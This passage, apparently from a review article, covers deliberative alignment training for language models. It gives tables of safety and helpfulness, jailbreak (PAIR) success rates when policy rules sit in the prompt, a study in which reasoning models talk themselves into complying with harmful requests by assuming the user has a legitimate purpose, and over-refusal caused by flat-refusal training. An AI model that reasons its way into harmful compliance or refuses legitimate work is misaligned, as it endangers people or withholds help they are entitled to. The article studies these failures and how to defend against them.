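| None | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Flat refusals | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Reasoning with detailed rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Reasoning with example cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

Reasoning about detailed rules made both models somewhat safer, but reasoning with example cases worked better in every column. Flat refusals often protected best but greatly reduced helpfulness. All the training reduced helpfulness on XSTest to some extent, unsurprisingly, since every training example was a hazardous request.

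Jin and colleagues explain the result with the example of a university instructor who wants attack code for students to use against a practice website in a closed lab. A model that follows a rule against generating cyberattacks will refuse, while a model that has learned from cases may consider whether anyone could reuse the code on a real target. They then used reinforcement learning with example cases, which made the models safer and reduced over-refusal.

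Another of their experiments points to a weakness in the method's second step, which depends on a model writing good answers when the policy is in its prompt. Adding the detailed rules to the prompt, without any training, made Deepthought more resistant to jailbreaks but made Llama much less resistant. PAIR's success rate rose from 44.4% to 78.3% against Llama-3-8B and from 33.6% to 58.5% against the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Jin and colleagues suggest that the models concentrated on the hazards listed in the rules and missed others. If so, the method requires a model that already reasons well, which is a good reason to train for reasoning first.

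*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) provides another reason for that order. It found that after harmless training on mathematics or code, models with safety training could reason themselves into complying with harmful requests, for example by assuming without evidence that the user had a legitimate purpose. Deliberative alignment puts safety training after reasoning training, so it can teach the model how to reason about such requests.

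However, the new reasoning doesn't entirely replace the old behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had seven reasoning models write policy-based training examples for six smaller models that didn't reason. Safer teachers didn't reliably produce safer students. Weak teachers also damaged their students' general ability. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the largest student, lost about half its performance on general tests after training on examples from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

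The researchers then sampled eight responses to each harmful request. For many requests where a student's single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight responses were safe. The students had learned to respond safely but did so inconsistently, and their unsafe answers often contained reasoning about safety.

To find out where the unsafe answers came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with the same model before the training. For every response, they calculated

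average change = mean over words of D_KL(trained model ‖ original model)

The trained model typically behaved more like the original when it wrote unsafe responses. This pattern was clearer in the models' internal representations. The researchers concluded that the unsafe behaviour was left over from the original model.

They used this to pick whichever of the eight responses had the internal representation least like the original model's. On average, the success rate of attacks fell by 28%, 31% and 35% on three benchmarks, and the benefit remained after reinforcement learning. However, performance also fell by about 8% on school mathematics and 11% on a test of general knowledge. The improvement shows that similarity to the original model is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the original model caused each failure, because any answer that skips the new safety reasoning will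 probably resemble what the model wrote before.

Neither test fully reproduces OpenAI's pipeline. Both began with models already trained as assistants, mostly with some safety training. If old behaviour persists even in those models, it could be a bigger problem when training starts from a helpful-only model, which has learned to comply with nearly everything. On the other hand, OpenAI used far more reinforcement learning and a stronger model, which wrote its own examples.

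### What developers disclose now

OpenAI described the order of its training clearly in 2024, but its newer documents are less specific. According to the training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model was trained on diverse, filtered datasets and learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which helps it follow the company's policies. That section doesn't give an order for helpfulness and safety training or mention a helpful-only starting model.

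OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports changes to alignment at several stages of training, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of responses during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also added protections for users under 18 during post-training. OpenAI therefore doesn't add safety only at the end. Its pipeline may still produce a helpful-only model partway through, but these documents don't establish that it does.

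OpenAI clearly still uses the ideas behind safe completion. Its main measure on its difficult safety tests is the share of cases in which the policy permits the model's response and actions. For agents, the tests cover what the model does as well as its final message. Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and was also more helpful with legitimate ones.

Anthropic still uses helpful-only versions of its models in testing, such as the one it used for the influence-campaign evaluation. This doesn't show whether such a model also writes training data for the released assistant, because the company could make one just for tests. *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the June 2026 launch of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, the two have the same parameters,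 but Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The extra protection therefore comes from outside the model, not from another stage of training.

Naming the training stages can still leave the method unclear. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, a post from June 2026, attributes the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models to supervised fine-tuning. One reader asked whether that term included training on the outputs of a model with a special system prompt, which is how deliberative alignment teaches its policy. The term could also cover training on rewritten drafts, as in Constitutional AI, or on refusals that people wrote.
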